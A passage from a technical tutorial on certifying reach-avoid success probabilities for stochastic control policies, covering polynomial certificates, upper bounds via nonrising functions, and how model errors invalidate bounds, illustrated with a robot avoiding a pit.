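The proof compares runs that start close together and have the same noise. A run that reaches the target safely has some room to spare at each step, because the safe set and the target don't include their boundaries. Any run that starts close enough to it therefore also succeeds, at least as early. So as the starting state changes slightly, the discounted success probability can't suddenly drop, and the λ required for that state can't suddenly jump up. On a closed and bounded set, the required λ therefore has a largest value, which is below one. The discounted success probability also gives a certificate of the auxiliary-function type.

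The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the certificate can be. Xue and Ong searched for polynomial certificates for a system with two variables. In simulations from 10,000 starting states, the lowest success rate was 0.8445. With an auxiliary function, polynomials of degree 8 couldn't prove a lower bound of even 0.70. Degree 10 was enough for 0.75, degree 12 for 0.80, and degree 20 for 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.9, the search failed at every degree, because so strong a discount gives late successes almost no weight.

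### Upper bounds

An upper bound can show that a policy doesn't meet a requirement. Suppose we search for a proof that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 and don't find one. If we can also prove that this probability is at most 0.85, then the search failed because the 0.9 bound is false.

To prove an upper bound, we reverse the inequalities. Cao and colleagues give a general version with two functions, but one nonnegative function is enough. The function must be at least 1 in the target, and at safe states outside the target it must not rise on average. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the success probability, by the same argument as for the gambler. We don't need a separate condition to rule out endless runs, because they don't count as successes.

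If the function doesn't rise under *any* action, the bound applies to every policy. Optimistic value iteration checks its guesses this way, and the guess of 0.89 that passed in the two-route example is such a bound. The function is zero in the pit, which also proves that the pit is a dead end.

Finding the lowest such bound is a *robust optimisation* problem, meaning that its constraints must hold for every value of some quantity, here the state. The linear programming method of Kariotoglou and colleagues has the same form but enforces only a sample of the constraints. Using sums of squares enforces them at every state, which proves the bound. Chen and colleagues note that their approach can produce upper bounds for problems with a deadline as well.

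### What if the model is wrong?

These proofs assume that we know the dynamics and the probability distribution of the noise. They also assume that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, which is doubtful for wind, since one strong gust often follows another. The proof by Žikelić and colleagues also requires a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof is still correct for the model, but the real robot's probability of success may be lower than the bound.

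Suppose the robot in the corridor really falls into the pit with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, and reaches the goal with probability 0.75. The long route then succeeds with probability 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, so the bound of 0.85 is false. The proof fails because the expected next value of B in the corridor is now 1.09, above its present value of 0.85.

Smaller errors do no harm, because with the values in the table, B still falls in the corridor as long as the probability of the pit is below about 0.114. A designer who knows only that this probability is between 0.05 and 0.15 can require B to fall for every value in the range. The worst case is 0.15, so she can prove any bound below 0.83. Chen and colleagues mention safety certificates that apply this idea to sets of possible noise distributions.

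Counting successes in real runs can also show that the model is wrong, for example if a robot with a proven bound of 0.85 succeeds in only 780 of 1,000 independent trials.
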